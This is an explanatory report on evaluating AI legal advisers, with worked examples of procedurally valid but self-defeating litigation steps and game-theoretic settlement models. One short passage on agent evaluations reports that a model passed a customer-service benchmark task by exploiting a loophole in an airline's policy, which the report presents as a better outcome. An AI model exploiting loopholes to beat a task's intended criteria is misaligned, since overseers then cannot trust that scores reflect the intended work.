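# Testing AI agents for strategic competence in lawsuits and other adversarial procedures

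## Lawsuits, procedural steps and AI advisers

A lawsuit is a dispute that two sides conduct before a court through a series of formal steps. Strategic competence is skill at choosing steps that serve the client, including doing nothing, given how the opponent and the court are likely to respond. AI models now advise people on these steps and draft the papers they require. It is fairly easy to test whether the advice is correct but harder to test whether it is good, because a step can be correct in every detail and still harm the person who takes it.

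Suppose a debt collector sues a woman, Maria, for $3,000 on a credit card that she last paid seven years ago. Her state gives creditors six years to sue, but Maria does not know this. She asks an AI model how to show good faith, and it explains how to write to the collector, acknowledge the debt, propose instalments and enclose a first $50. She sends the letter, which is lawful and polite. Maria had a strong defence, but she needed to tell the court that the suit came too late, because a judge will not ordinarily raise this for her. She may also have had a claim of her own, since federal law forbids collectors to sue over a debt that is past the limit. By sending the letter and the $50, she may have given up her defence. In many states a part payment or an acknowledgment may restart the period for suing, even after it has run out, according to *Can debt collectors collect a debt that’s several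 years old?*, a guide from the CFPB, the US consumer finance regulator.

Suits like this one are common. In twelve reporting states and territories, filings in the category that typically includes debt collection rose from about 86,000 in 2022 to more than 234,000 by early 2025, according to the National Center for State Courts' *Early data signals increased civil filings, decreased clearance rates in 2025*.

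### The stages of a civil case

State trial courts handle nearly all US cases, but their rules differ in detail. The account below uses federal figures because the federal courts follow one set of rules. The order of events is much the same in state and federal courts.

**Complaint.** The plaintiff, the side that sues, starts the case by filing a complaint that describes the harm, the defendant's part in it and the relief she wants. She then "serves" the complaint, which means formally delivering a copy to the defendant. According to the technology news site The Decoder, filing in federal court costs $405, roughly twice the fee in most state courts. A plaintiff who cannot pay may ask the court to waive the fee. Until the defendant answers, the plaintiff can generally drop the case without anyone's permission.

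**Answer.** A private defendant generally has 21 days to respond, according to U.S. Courts, the federal judiciary's public guide. In the answer he admits or denies each allegation and raises his defences, such as that the plaintiff waited too long. Writing it takes little besides time, but it limits his options later. If he doesn't respond, the plaintiff can ask for a default judgment, which is a win without any contest over the facts. If he answers but omits a defence, he may lose it, and admissions are hard to take back.

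**Motion to dismiss.** Before answering the complaint, the defendant can file a motion (a request for a ruling) asking the judge to throw the case out because the court has no authority over it, the plaintiff served the papers wrongly, she has no real stake in the matter, or the law offers no remedy for what she describes. This requires a written argument, usually by a lawyer. If the motion succeeds, the case may end cheaply, though judges often let a plaintiff repair a faulty complaint. If it fails, the defendant has paid for the argument and must still answer. He forfeits some objections, including faulty service, if he leaves them out of his first motion.

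**Discovery.** Both sides now demand information from each other through document requests, written questions and depositions, in which lawyers question a witness under oath before trial. A deposition commits the witness to one account, which the other side can sometimes bring up at trial. The judge usually sets the timetable, and a party that misses the deadline for gathering evidence may have to proceed without it.

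Costs also climb during discovery. In suits over injuries on someone else's property, lawyers and paralegals typically spent at least twice as many hours on discovery as on starting the case, according to the National Center for State Courts' *Estimating the Cost of Civil Litigation* (2013). Hannaford-Agor's *Benefits and Costs of Civil Justice Reform* gives median litigation costs ranging from $43,238 for a car accident case to $122,140 for malpractice, with contract disputes at $90,575. Those estimates are more than a decade old, so current costs are probably higher. The Federal Judicial Center's *Litigation Costs in Civil Cases* (2010) links higher costs to larger stakes, longer cases, trials, and requests for electronic records from both sides. Costs like these keep lawyers out of small disputes. In a 2008 survey that IAALS, a legal reform institute at the University of Denver, helped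 to run, experienced trial lawyers said they regularly turned away cases that were not worth the expense. The median threshold they gave was $100,000, far more than Maria's $3,000.

**Summary judgment.** Either side can ask the judge to decide all or part of the case without a trial, arguing that no factual dispute requires a trial and that the law clearly favours one result. The request usually takes three rounds of written argument: the motion, the opponent's response and a reply. If the judge decides the whole case this way, it ends in that court. If she decides only part of it, the rest goes to trial.

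**Settlement.** The two sides can agree to end the case at any time, even while a jury is deliberating, and judges encourage them to settle. Each side pays its legal bills so far and gives up the chance of a better result. A settlement normally ends the claim, so a plaintiff who later finds stronger evidence cannot seek more money. The terms often stay private, so outsiders have trouble learning who did well.

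**Trial.** The plaintiff presents her witnesses first and must show that her claims are more likely true than not. Trial is the most expensive way to finish a case and by far the rarest. Of the 407,379 federal civil cases that ended in the year to September 2025, 1,681 (0.4%) reached trial, according to U.S. Courts' *Table C-4*. The share was 4.3% in 1990, according to U.S. Courts' *Table 4.10*. Most procedural steps therefore help or harm a party by influencing a settlement or a judge's ruling before trial.

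**Appeal.** The loser can ask a higher court to review the result, usually within 30 days of the judgment in federal civil cases. This requires another fee and another round of written argument. The appeal judges work from the lower court's record. They hear no new witnesses and will not normally consider a point that nobody raised in the lower court, so an omission early in a case can decide an appeal years later. U.S. Courts' *Civil Cases* explains that a court reporter takes down the lawyers' objections during the trial for this reason.

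### What makes a setting adversarial and procedural

Companies test AI models heavily on programming, which is a useful contrast with lawsuits. A coding agent that breaks a program can run the tests, see the failure and restore the old version, and it has no opponent trying to make the program fail.

A litigant faces an opponent who responds to each move, and must persuade a decision-maker who may not reveal her thinking until she rules. Deadlines force litigants to make choices before they know all the facts. The worst problem for anyone who learns by trial and error is that many moves are permanent. A litigant cannot undo a signed settlement or, in most cases, raise an objection after missing the chance to make it.

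Many procedures outside the ordinary civil courts work this way. A US taxpayer who disputes a bill from the tax authority generally has 90 days after the formal notice to petition the Tax Court. If she misses that deadline, she must usually pay first and sue for a refund. In an immigration hearing, a government lawyer argues for removal before an immigration judge, and a person who wants asylum must generally have applied within a year of arriving. Patent disputes offer an especially stark example of an irreversible move. A company facing an infringement suit can ask the Patent Office to cancel the patent, but if the office upholds the patent in a final decision, the company cannot then make any argument in court that it raised, or reasonably could have raised, before the office.

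### Three questions about advice

Is the advice legally accurate? An adviser who cites an invented case, or gives the wrong time limit, fails here.

A step is valid if the rules permit it and the person has drafted, filed and timed it correctly. For example, a defendant in federal court usually has 21 days after being served to answer a complaint, so an answer filed on day 22 may be late even if its legal arguments are sound.

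Maria's letter did not serve her interests. Her adviser told her nothing false and the letter broke no rule, but it left her in a worse position than other options she had that afternoon, including sending the collector nothing.

A careful clerk with a rulebook and a calendar can settle most disputes about validity, and most disputes about accuracy can be settled in a good law library. But whether a step serves the client depends on a forecast of what the collector will do next, how the judge is likely to rule, and what the alternatives would have brought. It also depends on what the client wants, which may be money, speed, privacy or an end to the matter.

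A *locally valid step* is a procedural move that the rules permit and that the person has drafted, filed and timed correctly. A *self-defeating step* is a locally valid step that leaves the person who takes it worse off than an available alternative would have. This is judged on what she or her adviser could have known at the time, so bad luck alone does not make a step self-defeating. Maria's letter qualifies because anyone who asked for the date of her last payment could have seen the danger.

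### AI in legal work in late 2026

Lawyers use AI mostly to write and to read. *Which AI Product Is Most Popular Among Law Firms?* (Ambrogi, 2026) reports on an International Legal Technology Association survey of more than 500 firms, in which 94% said they were using or exploring generative AI, up from 80% a year earlier. That figure is weak evidence of adoption, because "exploring" can mean very little and the firms all belong to a technology association. The figures for specific uses are more informative, with first drafts, meeting notes, legal research and summaries of long documents each at between 73% and 79%. The most popular product was Microsoft 365 Copilot, a general office assistant, at 76% of firms, well ahead of the specialist legal tools.

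People without lawyers use AI too. US sources call them "pro se" litigants, and this report calls them *self-represented litigants*. The share of federal civil cases brought by self-represented plaintiffs recently rose from about 11% to 16.8%. Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* (November 2026) reports signs of AI drafting in more than a third of the complaints examined from Santa Clara County, California, compared with almost none in 2022. AI drafting is hard to detect reliably in legal writing, which is full of stock phrases. One detector flagged from 10% to 98% of the same complaints depending on its settings, so the researchers calibrated their estimate against filings with fabricated citations, which were almost certainly drafted with AI. KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* (2026) notes that the sample left out debt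 collection cases, so the study provides no direct evidence about defendants like Maria.

Stanford University's *AI tools aim to help tenants in eviction court* (2026) describes a project with the Los Angeles Superior Court to flag errors in eviction cases and direct tenants without lawyers to legal help. *LLM Agents in Law* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys dozens of systems that researchers have built to search case law, predict judgments, check compliance and simulate whole trials or mediations. One of them, LegalSim, simulates legal disputes to look for "procedurally valid yet harmful strategies", which is close to the problem here but from the perspective of the person doing the harm.

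### Testing an AI adviser

An *AI agent* is an AI model that uses tools to take a series of actions, whereas a plain chatbot gives only a single reply. A legal agent might search a court's records, read the complaint, question the client, and draft and file an answer. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a common scoring method for comparing systems.

The rest of the vocabulary comes from software testing. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, defines a task as a single test with set inputs and success criteria, and a trial as one attempt at a task. Testers run several trials because a model's output varies. This variation matters a lot when a client gets only one attempt. An agent that succeeds in 75% of trials has only about a 42% chance of succeeding three times in a row. The trajectory is the full sequence of the agent's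 actions and messages in one run, and the outcome is the state of the world at the end. An agent may say it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the airline's database.

A legal test has no such database. An evaluator can confirm that the agent filed the answer, but whether filing it helped the client depends on events that a simple test does not include. Evaluators often use a *rubric* instead, which is a list of expert-written criteria that a human or a second AI model marks as met or not met. They can also simulate some of the missing events. A *simulated client* is an AI model or program that plays the person who wants advice and reveals facts if the agent asks for them. A *simulated opponent* plays the other side and responds to what the agent files.

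Fixed scoring can also rate an agent too high or too low. Anthropic reports that its model Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking task on a customer service benchmark because it found a loophole in the airline's policy. Its solution was better for the customer than the one the testers had in mind. Skilled litigators routinely look for loopholes too, so anyone who scores legal strategy should expect this problem.

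There are four main views on how to judge the advice that AI legal advisers give. Under the expert-rubric view, experienced lawyers can write down in advance what good advice on a given case must contain, and a grader can check for it. Supporters of a simulated client argue that bad advice often begins when the adviser accepts the user's story and never asks for the fact that would change the answer. Supporters of a simulated opponent argue that the test must include the other side's reply, because a step is only as good as the position it leaves after that reply. The fourth view is that only the results of real litigants count. MLex's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success* describes research in which those results have hardly changed for self-represented people since AI tools became common.

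## How a valid step can defeat the person who takes it

Invented citations, the best-known failure of AI in court, are different from the problem with Maria's letter. In *Kruse v. Karlen*, a 2024 appeal in Missouri, a man without a lawyer used AI to write his brief, and 22 of its 24 case citations were fake. The court ordered him to pay $10,000. *Confidentiality of AI Conversations* (Vyas) cites a running count of at least 979 such incidents by March 2026, 683 of them in the United States.

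A fake citation is a legal error. Anyone can detect it by looking up the case, and it is wrong no matter who the client is or what the other side does. Frivolous filings are also legal errors, because court rules forbid them. The insurer Nippon Life alleges that ChatGPT helped a litigant produce such filings.

A self-defeating step passes those checks. The harm comes from a fact outside the document, such as the date of Maria's last payment, so changing that fact can turn a blunder into good advice without altering a word of the filing. Test designers can use this by writing pairs of cases that differ only in that fact. The six mechanisms below are common, but the list is not complete. Each description assumes a checker, human or AI, who compares one step at a time with the rules.

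### Giving up a right

A court can bind a defendant only if it has personal jurisdiction, or power over that particular person or company. This usually depends on the defendant's ties to the state. Suppose a Florida factory buys a second-hand machine that fails, and sues the manufacturer in a Florida federal court. The manufacturer is in Oregon and has never done business in Florida. Its AI adviser finds that the complaint leaves out something the law requires, and drafts a motion to dismiss on that ground alone. The company files the motion on day 15, and the judge denies it. The company then hires a lawyer who wants to argue that a Florida court has no power over an Oregon manufacturer, but it is too late to raise that defense.

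A defendant can lose defenses by filing a valid motion to dismiss under *Rule 12. Defenses and Objections*, the federal rule on responding to a complaint. The rule allows such a motion on seven grounds, which CALI's *Motions to Dismiss and Waiver Under Federal Rule 12*, a law-school exercise, takes students through. Under Rule 12(g), a defendant who has made one such motion generally cannot make another on a ground that was available the first time. If the omitted ground is lack of personal jurisdiction, the wrong location for the case, a defective summons or faulty service, the defendant loses it permanently under Rule 12(h) and cannot raise it in the answer either.

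A defendant can raise the other three grounds later. For example, it can still argue at trial that the complaint describes no legal wrong. So the Oregon company could have argued jurisdiction first and the faulty complaint later without losing either argument.

Our checker would find that the motion is on time, properly laid out and perhaps well argued. The defect is a missing paragraph on jurisdiction, and detecting it would require information about where the company does business. If the company had its headquarters in Florida, it would have no jurisdiction defence to lose, and the motion would be better without that paragraph.

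### Using up a single chance

Section 2255 of the federal judicial code lets a federal prisoner ask the court that sentenced him to set aside his conviction or sentence. His first request faces relatively few restrictions, but a second needs permission from an appeals court, which can give it only for strong new evidence of innocence or a new constitutional rule that the Supreme Court has applied to past cases.

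The U.S. Supreme Court's *Castro v. United States* (2003) is the leading case on how a prisoner can use up that attempt by accident. In 1994 Hernan Castro, acting without a lawyer, filed a motion for a new trial in his drug case. The government replied that his claims belonged under section 2255. The judge denied the motion and twice called it a section 2255 motion, and Castro did not object to the label when he appealed. In 1997 he filed what he called a section 2255 motion, with a new claim that his lawyer had represented him badly. The lower courts dismissed it because they counted it as his second.

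The Supreme Court disagreed. Before a judge relabels an unrepresented prisoner's filing as a first section 2255 motion, she must tell him she intends to, warn him that any later motion will face the restrictions, and let him withdraw the filing or add every claim he has. If she does not, the filing does not count as his first motion. Castro's failure to appeal the relabelling made no difference, because a prisoner who gets no warning has no reason to think the label matters.

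Castro's 1994 motion was more bad luck than a self-defeating step, because Congress did not impose the present limits on second motions until 1996 and no adviser could have warned him about them. An adviser today should know about those limits, and the ruling only partly protects a prisoner who makes the same move, because the warnings apply only when a judge changes the motion's label. If an AI adviser drafts a motion labeled "section 2255" with one weak claim, *Castro* requires no warning, and the prisoner uses up his only attempt that is not subject to the limits on second motions.

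Even a prisoner who has been warned may choose badly. Justice Scalia, who agreed with the result but not the reasoning, objected that the new procedure gave prisoners no way to insist that the court rule on the motion as filed. The problem also continued after the decision. In 2022 the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, agreed to consider whether a judge had wrongly treated a prisoner's request for a lawyer as his first section 2255 motion.

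A checker would see a motion with the right heading, accurate law and a real claim, but would miss the claims the prisoner left out. But if the prisoner has no other claim and the deadline (generally one year after the conviction becomes final) is tomorrow, he should file the one-claim motion today.

### Restarting a clock

In a state where a partial payment revives an old debt, Maria's $50 payment may give the collector another six years to sue for the whole $3,000.

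You can't tell this from the letter, because it doesn't give the date of Maria's last payment. A checker would find that she may lawfully write to the collector, that the balance is correct and that the proposed instalments add up. It might even give the adviser extra marks for encouraging her to be honest about what she owes.

The outcome also depends on where Maria lives. Under section 214-i of New York's civil practice law, in force since 2022, no payment or promise revives a consumer credit debt once the state's three-year period has expired. If Maria lived there, her mistake would probably have cost her only $50.

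Now suppose she last paid two years ago and has no other defence. The limit doesn't protect her, the collector will probably win, and a judgment could let it take money from her wages. A letter offering instalments, with $50 enclosed, may then be the best thing she can send.

### Shifting costs

In the United States each side normally pays its own lawyers, whoever wins. The loser usually pays the winner's "costs", a much smaller category that includes filing fees and transcripts. Rule 68 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure lets a defendant use those costs to put pressure on a plaintiff by formally offering to accept a judgment against itself for a stated sum. The plaintiff has 14 days to accept. If she lets the offer lapse and later wins a judgment that is no better, she must pay the costs that arose after the offer.

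That penalty is minor in many cases, but the Supreme Court's 1985 decision in *Marek v. Chesny* shows when it is not. Police officers answering a domestic disturbance call shot and killed Alfred Chesny's adult son, and Chesny sued them under federal civil rights law. Before trial, the officers offered him $100,000, including his costs and lawyers' fees up to that point. He refused, and the jury awarded him $60,000.

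Civil rights plaintiffs who win can usually make the defendant pay their lawyers. Chesny asked for $171,692 in fees and costs, of which about $32,000 came from before the offer. But the civil rights statute describes attorney's fees as "part of the costs", so the Court held, six to three, that Rule 68 cut off his later fees too. The Court compared the $100,000 offer with a judgment worth $92,000 (the $60,000 award plus $32,000 in earlier fees and costs). Because the judgment was $8,000 less than the offer, the officers did not have to pay the remaining $139,692.

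A test should vary the amount of the offer. If the officers had offered $90,000, the same verdict would have beaten the offer, and Chesny could have asked for all his reasonable fees. So a plaintiff who expects a $60,000 verdict should refuse $90,000 but think very hard before refusing $100,000. The statute behind the claim also matters. Federal wage law lists attorney's fees separately from costs, so a worker who turns down an offer in an overtime case generally risks much less.

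A checker that examines each step separately is especially weak here because the plaintiff can refuse an offer by doing nothing for 14 days, as she is entitled to do, which leaves no filing to check. The verdict is not a reliable test of the refusal either, because judging the refusal requires an estimate of what the case was worth on the day of the offer.

### Closing another forum

A company sued over a patent can challenge the patent before a panel of Patent Office judges, in a procedure called inter partes review. This route is attractive because the company needs to show only that the patent is more likely than not invalid, whereas in court it needs clear and convincing evidence. It must file within a year of being served with the lawsuit.

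For each part of the patent that a final written decision covers, section 315(e) of the patent statute bars the company from later using in court the arguments it made, or reasonably could have made, at the patent office.

Suppose the company's engineers find two old journal articles that describe the supposed invention. To save money, its AI adviser builds the petition around the stronger article and keeps the other in reserve for trial. The patent office upholds the patent. The company had the second article in its files and so could reasonably have raised it in the petition, which means it can no longer use the article at trial. A checker who reads the petition would find a complete document, filed on time, with a decent argument. She would see the danger only if she knew about the separate lawsuit and the article that the petition leaves out.

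The plan would work if the evidence saved for court were an old machine instead of an old article. In this type of review, the office can consider only earlier patents and printed publications, so a company that knows of a similar machine sold years before the patent can generally save that argument for court. In *Ingenico v. IOENGINE* (2025), the Federal Circuit, which hears patent appeals, let a challenger argue in court that the invention had already been in public use and on sale, even though the challenger relied partly on printed documents.

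### Revealing information

A litigant who confides in a chatbot may be creating evidence that the other side can use. Vyas describes how an opponent could obtain it in a civil case. At a deposition, the opposing lawyer asks the litigant whether she consulted ChatGPT about the lawsuit. If she says yes, he sends her a formal request for the conversations. She has 30 days to object, and she has to know which objection to make.

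Two doctrines might help her. Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications with a lawyer made to get legal advice. The work-product doctrine protects material that someone prepares for a lawsuit, although an opponent who shows a substantial need for it can sometimes get it. A lawyer's opinions and theories receive almost complete protection, but courts disagree about whether a self-represented litigant's opinions do.

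On February 10, 2026, two federal judges applied these doctrines to chatbots and reached opposite results. In the New York case, Bradley Heppner, an executive facing fraud charges, had used Claude to write reports on his possible defence, which his lawyers had not asked him to do. The FBI seized about 31 of these documents when it searched his home. In *United States v. Heppner*, Rakoff (2026) ruled that neither doctrine covered them, because Claude is not a lawyer, Anthropic's privacy policy told users that the company might pass their data to third parties, and the reports did not reflect the lawyers' strategy. Sending them to his lawyers afterwards could not make them privileged. If Heppner had typed in anything confidential that his lawyers had told him, he had also given up the privilege over that information.

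In Michigan, the defendants in *Warner v. Gilbarco* asked a self-represented plaintiff for every question she had put to an AI tool about the case, every answer and every document she had uploaded. The judge denied the request. He treated the material as her work product and found that she had not given up that protection by using an AI program, because such programs are "tools, not persons".

Most later rulings on civil litigants' own chats have been closer to Michigan's. Bean Kinney's *AI Discovery After Heppner* recounts that a Colorado judge in *Morgan v. V2X* distinguished Heppner's case because a self-represented litigant is "simultaneously the party and the advocate". A New Mexico judge adopted that reasoning in April, according to Charlotin's *AI Privilege*, a database of such decisions. Lee, Ryan and colleagues (2026) of the law firm Jones Walker report that a Texas judge protected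 a litigant's ChatGPT conversations in early June, and that the next day a New York state judge blocked a subpoena for another litigant's entire ChatGPT account.

The protection is incomplete. The Texas judge still ordered the plaintiff to disclose all the discovery materials it had shared with ChatGPT, plus some pages that did not qualify as work product, according to Foley & Lardner's *Texas Business Court Weighs In on Discoverability of AI Prompts* (2026). The Colorado plaintiff had to name any AI tool he had used with the other side's confidential documents. Expert witnesses get less protection than litigants. In a federal case described in Minerva26's *The AI Prompts Your Expert Created Just Became Required Disclosures* (2026), nobody had kept a complete record of the prompts an expert's team used to choose her documents, and the court ruled that those prompts were part of the basis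 for her opinions.

Criminal defendants also face search warrants, and a valid warrant can cover even privileged papers. *AI Privilege and the Legal Services Crisis* (Roth and Wexler, 2026) reports that in June 2026 a judge rejected a defendant's attempt to use privilege to block a warrant for his ChatGPT conversations. Privilege may still limit what investigators can read once they have the files.

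Roth and Wexler think Rakoff got the law wrong. They point out that the federal rules protect documents a party prepares, even without a lawyer's involvement, and argue that privilege should cover a chat if the client needed it to get effective help from a lawyer. They accept that Heppner might have lost anyway. The rule's text supports them on work product in civil cases, since it covers material prepared "by or for another party or its representative". But the Fifth Circuit, another federal appeals court, has held that a client's own documents get no such protection. The 2026 rulings described here come from trial judges, who do not bind one another. An AI adviser in December 2026 therefore cannot honestly promise a user that their conversation will stay private.

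Some disclosures are plain legal errors. Alan Tillman, who was representing himself in a trademark suit brought by Airbnb, gave OpenAI's Codex agent access to a folder that held Airbnb's confidential files. He argued that he had uploaded nothing because the files stayed on his own drive. *Kansas court says an AI agent's folder access was submission* (Robinson, 2026) reports that a Kansas magistrate judge ruled against him on December 2, 2026, finding that he had broken a court order that required him to certify certain safeguards in writing first. A checker who had the order could have caught the violation.

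Heppner broke no rule by talking to Claude. Rakoff believed his ruling was the first in the US on the question, so nobody could have told Heppner for certain how it would come out, but he could have read the privacy policy. A checker who graded his reports might have found the law accurate and the defence sensible, but would have missed that the reports existed in a form prosecutors could use. Careful advice can add to this risk. An adviser who asks Maria when she last paid can save her from sending the letter, but her answer goes into a log that the collector may later request.

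Rakoff wrote that if Heppner's lawyers had directed him to use Claude, it might arguably have counted as their agent, and the same conversations might have been privileged.

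## What game theory says a step is worth

To decide sensibly whether to accept $100,000, Chesny needed an estimate of what his case was worth that day. Economists have had a method for making such estimates since about 1970. It comes from game theory, the study of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide, and it also works for motions and letters. Shavell (2003), in *Economic Analysis of Litigation and the Legal Process*, points out that a litigant estimating what a legal step will gain her often has to consider the other side's reaction as well as the court's.

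### The settlement range

Suppose a caterer sues a hotel that cancelled a large contract. She will get $100,000 if she wins at trial, both sides think she has a 50% chance, and a trial would cost each of them $20,000. The *expected value* of a choice is the average of its possible results, weighted by their probabilities. For the caterer, the expected value of a trial is half of $100,000 minus her $20,000 in costs, or $30,000, so she should accept any settlement offer above that. The hotel would lose $50,000 on average and spend $20,000 whether it wins or loses, so it should be willing to pay up to $70,000 to settle.

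More generally, let D be the damages, p the probability that the plaintiff wins, and c each side's trial cost. The plaintiff will accept any settlement of at least pD − c, and the defendant will pay up to pD + c. Both sides prefer any sum between these limits, called the *settlement range*, to a trial. The range is 2c wide because avoiding a trial saves each side c. If they split the total saving evenly, they settle at the midpoint, pD, which is $50,000 here.

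Shavell credits Friedman, Landes and Gould with first setting out this model between 1969 and 1973. He credits Posner, and some of his own work, with developing it. Economists still start from the idea that settling saves trial costs and avoids risk. *Settlement of Litigation May Increase or Decrease Deterrence and Social Welfare* (Shavell, 2026) calls this the most obvious effect of settling.

The model gives a range of possible settlements, and choosing the midpoint requires an extra assumption. In an example from *Suit and Settlement vs. Trial* (Shavell, 1981), the parties could settle anywhere between $4,000 and $6,500. The amount depends on their bargaining power and skill, which Shavell leaves out of the analysis.

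### Pricing a motion

The caterer's AI adviser suggests an early motion for summary judgment, which would cost $5,000 and have a 10% chance of winning the whole $100,000. The motion has to include evidence, so she would attach an email chain with her business partner that shows when the hotel signed. Further down the chain, the partner wonders whether the hotel had a right to cancel. If the judge denies the motion, her chance of winning at trial will fall from 50% to 40%, because the hotel will have read that email.

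Game theorists handle a series of decisions by *backward induction*, which means solving the last stage first and working back to the present. If the judge denies the motion, the caterer's minimum is $20,000, the hotel's maximum is $60,000, and they settle at $40,000. If the judge grants it, she gets $100,000. The value of filing is therefore:

0.1 × $100,000 + 0.9 × $40,000 − $5,000 = $41,000

If she doesn't file the motion, she settles for $50,000. Filing it makes her $9,000 worse off on average, even if it is on time, accurate and well argued.

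The whole $9,000 expected loss comes from the email, because she has a 90% chance of losing $10,000 in settlement value. Apart from the email, the motion breaks even, since a 10% chance of turning $50,000 into $100,000 is worth $5,000, which is exactly what the motion costs. An adviser who compared only the fee with the odds would therefore call it a fair bet.

The motion would be worth filing if its chance of success, q, were above 25%. At 25%, filing breaks even because q × $100,000 + (1 − q) × $40,000 − $5,000 equals $50,000.

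This calculation assumes that the caterer cares only about the average outcome. Most people also mind risk when the stakes are large compared with what they own. Shavell gives the example of a plaintiff with $5,000 who could spend $1,000 on a suit for $10,000. If she were indifferent to risk, she would sue whenever her chance of winning was above 10%. Under a standard model of risk aversion, she needs a chance of about 13.5%. Risk aversion also makes the caterer's motion less attractive, because filing replaces a $50,000 settlement with a gamble between $95,000 and $35,000 after costs.

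The motion loses her money on average even if the split is uneven. It costs her $7,000 if the hotel bargains so well that she always gets her minimum, and $11,000 if she always gets the hotel's maximum. The break-even chance of success is more sensitive to the split, changing from about 19% to 37.5%.

The calculation also leaves out what the hotel would have to spend to oppose the motion. That expense can change the answer, for reasons covered below in the discussion of suits filed only to get a settlement.

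### When the two sides disagree

In the basic model, settlement fails only if the two sides disagree about what would happen at trial. A deal is possible, Shavell shows, as long as the plaintiff's estimate of the expected judgment exceeds the defendant's by no more than their combined trial costs. The caterer and the hotel would spend $40,000 between them, so their estimates of her chances can differ by up to 40 percentage points. If the claim were for $1 million and the trial cost the same, the limit would be 4 points. (Bigger cases usually cost more to try, which pushes the limit back up.)

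A plaintiff's confidence can lead to a trial only if she is much more confident than the defendant thinks she should be. If the hotel agrees that the caterer has a 90% chance of winning, it will pay her more to settle.

An adviser who overstates her chances can therefore cost her money. Suppose her real chance of winning is still 50%, but her adviser tells her it is 95%. She will refuse anything below $75,000 and the hotel will not pay more than $70,000, so they will go to trial. The trial is worth $30,000 to her, which is $20,000 less than the settlement she could have had, even if every paper she files is correct.

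People are often overconfident. *Pretrial negotiations under optimism* describes a 1983 experiment by Neale and Bazerman on arbitration in which the arbitrator must choose one side's final offer. On average, participants put the chance that their own offer would win at 68%, though the average should have been close to 50%. The same bias could make the caterer's motion look attractive. If she thinks it has a 30% chance of success, she will value it at $53,000 and file.

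Friedman and Wittman (2003), in *Litigation with Symmetric Bargaining and Two-Sided Incomplete Information*, accept the criticism that these early models leave out how each side should react when it learns that the other disagrees. If the hotel flatly refuses to pay $50,000, the caterer should at least ask herself what the hotel knows.

### When one side knows more

A defendant often knows better than the plaintiff whether he was careless. *Litigation and Settlement under Imperfect Information* (Bebchuk, 1984) models how this gap in knowledge can prevent a settlement.

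In an example from Shavell, a plaintiff could win $100,000, and a trial would cost each side $10,000. She faces one of three kinds of defendant and cannot tell which. Ten percent of defendants would certainly lose at trial, 60% would lose half the time, and 30% would lose one time in five. Each defendant knows his own chances. She can make one settlement demand, and if the defendant refuses it, they go to trial.

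| Her demand | Defendants who pay | Her average result |
|---|---|---|
| $30,000 | All | $30,000 |
| $60,000 | Those with a 100% or 50% chance of losing | $45,000 |
| $110,000 | Only those certain to lose | $38,000 |

She should demand $60,000. Three times in ten the defendant will refuse, and she will then net an average of $10,000 at trial when she could have had $30,000 by asking for less. The demand is still the best choice she can make with what she knows, although anyone who graded her on one of those cases would call it a mistake.

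*Settlement and Trial* (Daughety and Reinganum, 2014) describes Jennifer Reinganum and Louis Wilde's 1986 analysis of a plaintiff who knows how much harm she suffered when the defendant does not. The plaintiff makes the offer, so the size of her demand is a clue to how much harm she suffered. The defendant has to refuse high demands more often than low ones, or every plaintiff would claim to have suffered the worst harm.

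These models are simpler than real disputes. *Litigation and Selection* notes that the great majority give private information to only one side and usually allow only one take-it-or-leave-it offer. Shavell warns that the choice of who makes the offer and how many rounds to allow is essentially arbitrary, yet strongly affects the predicted settlement.

They are still useful for judging when to disclose something, because the other side also draws conclusions from silence. Suppose a defendant thinks that plaintiffs who say nothing about their losses have usually lost about $10,000. A plaintiff who can prove she lost $20,000 should normally show him the proof, since he will otherwise offer too little. But Shavell adds a case in which she should keep quiet, because showing her evidence early would give the defendant time to find an expert who can cut her award to $15,000. After trial costs of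 $3,000, she could then expect to net only $12,000, so he can offer her that. If she surprises him at trial, she nets $17,000.

An adviser therefore has to ask whether the other side could use the information, and whether it will get the information anyway. If the hotel is certain to get the caterer's emails in discovery before it will discuss a settlement, her case is already worth only $40,000, and filing the motion, which is worth $41,000, is slightly better than doing nothing.

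### Suits worth filing only for the settlement

Better information doesn't always produce an early settlement. *Stalling, Conflict, and Settlement* (Hubbard 2018) shows that a defendant may do best to stall until the plaintiff sues, even when both sides know everything. The plaintiff may have to pay for a complaint just to get the defendant to bargain.

Even a plaintiff who would never go to trial can profit from filing suit. In the main example in *A Model in Which Suits Are Brought for Their Nuisance Value* (Rosenberg and Shavell, 1985), a plaintiff can file for $25. A trial would cost her $100 and give her a 1% chance of winning $1,000. Defending the case would cost the defendant $200.

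Backward induction starts with the plaintiff's decision about whether to go to trial. She would drop the case, because she would not spend $100 for an average return of $10. The defendant knows this, but she will drop it only if he defends himself, which costs $200. If he ignores her, he loses $1,000 by default. So if she demands $180, he should pay, which leaves her $155 ahead after her $25 filing fee.

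In this model, a suit is profitable if filing costs less than both the defence and the amount at stake. A plaintiff who can credibly threaten to go to trial can get more. If she had a 70% chance of winning the $1,000 and a trial would cost her $250, she would go to trial. She could then demand up to $900, which is the $200 cost of the defence plus the $700 the defendant would expect to lose.

The nuisance suit works only if each side pays its own lawyers. If the loser paid for both, the defendant could fight the weak claim for free and the plaintiff would not file it. Rosenberg and Shavell also assume that both sides know all the figures. They note that a defendant who expects many nuisance suits might fight one to discourage the others, or prepare evidence once and use it in every case. If 1,000 suits share $20,000 of preparation and each needs another $50 of work, the defence costs $70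 a case.

A plaintiff who wouldn't go to trial can also profit from threatening to, if the defendant can't tell her apart from plaintiffs who would. Shavell imagines that 90% of plaintiffs have lost $100 and 10% have lost $20, and that a trial costs each plaintiff $30 and the defendant $25. Only the plaintiffs with large losses would go to trial, but the defendant does best to offer everyone $70.

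Maria's case partly fits the nuisance model, because the debt collector will win by default if she does not respond. But her best defence, that the time limit has passed, costs little to raise because she can do so in her answer. An adviser who helps her write that answer lowers the cost of defending the case, so she should be willing to pay less to settle it.

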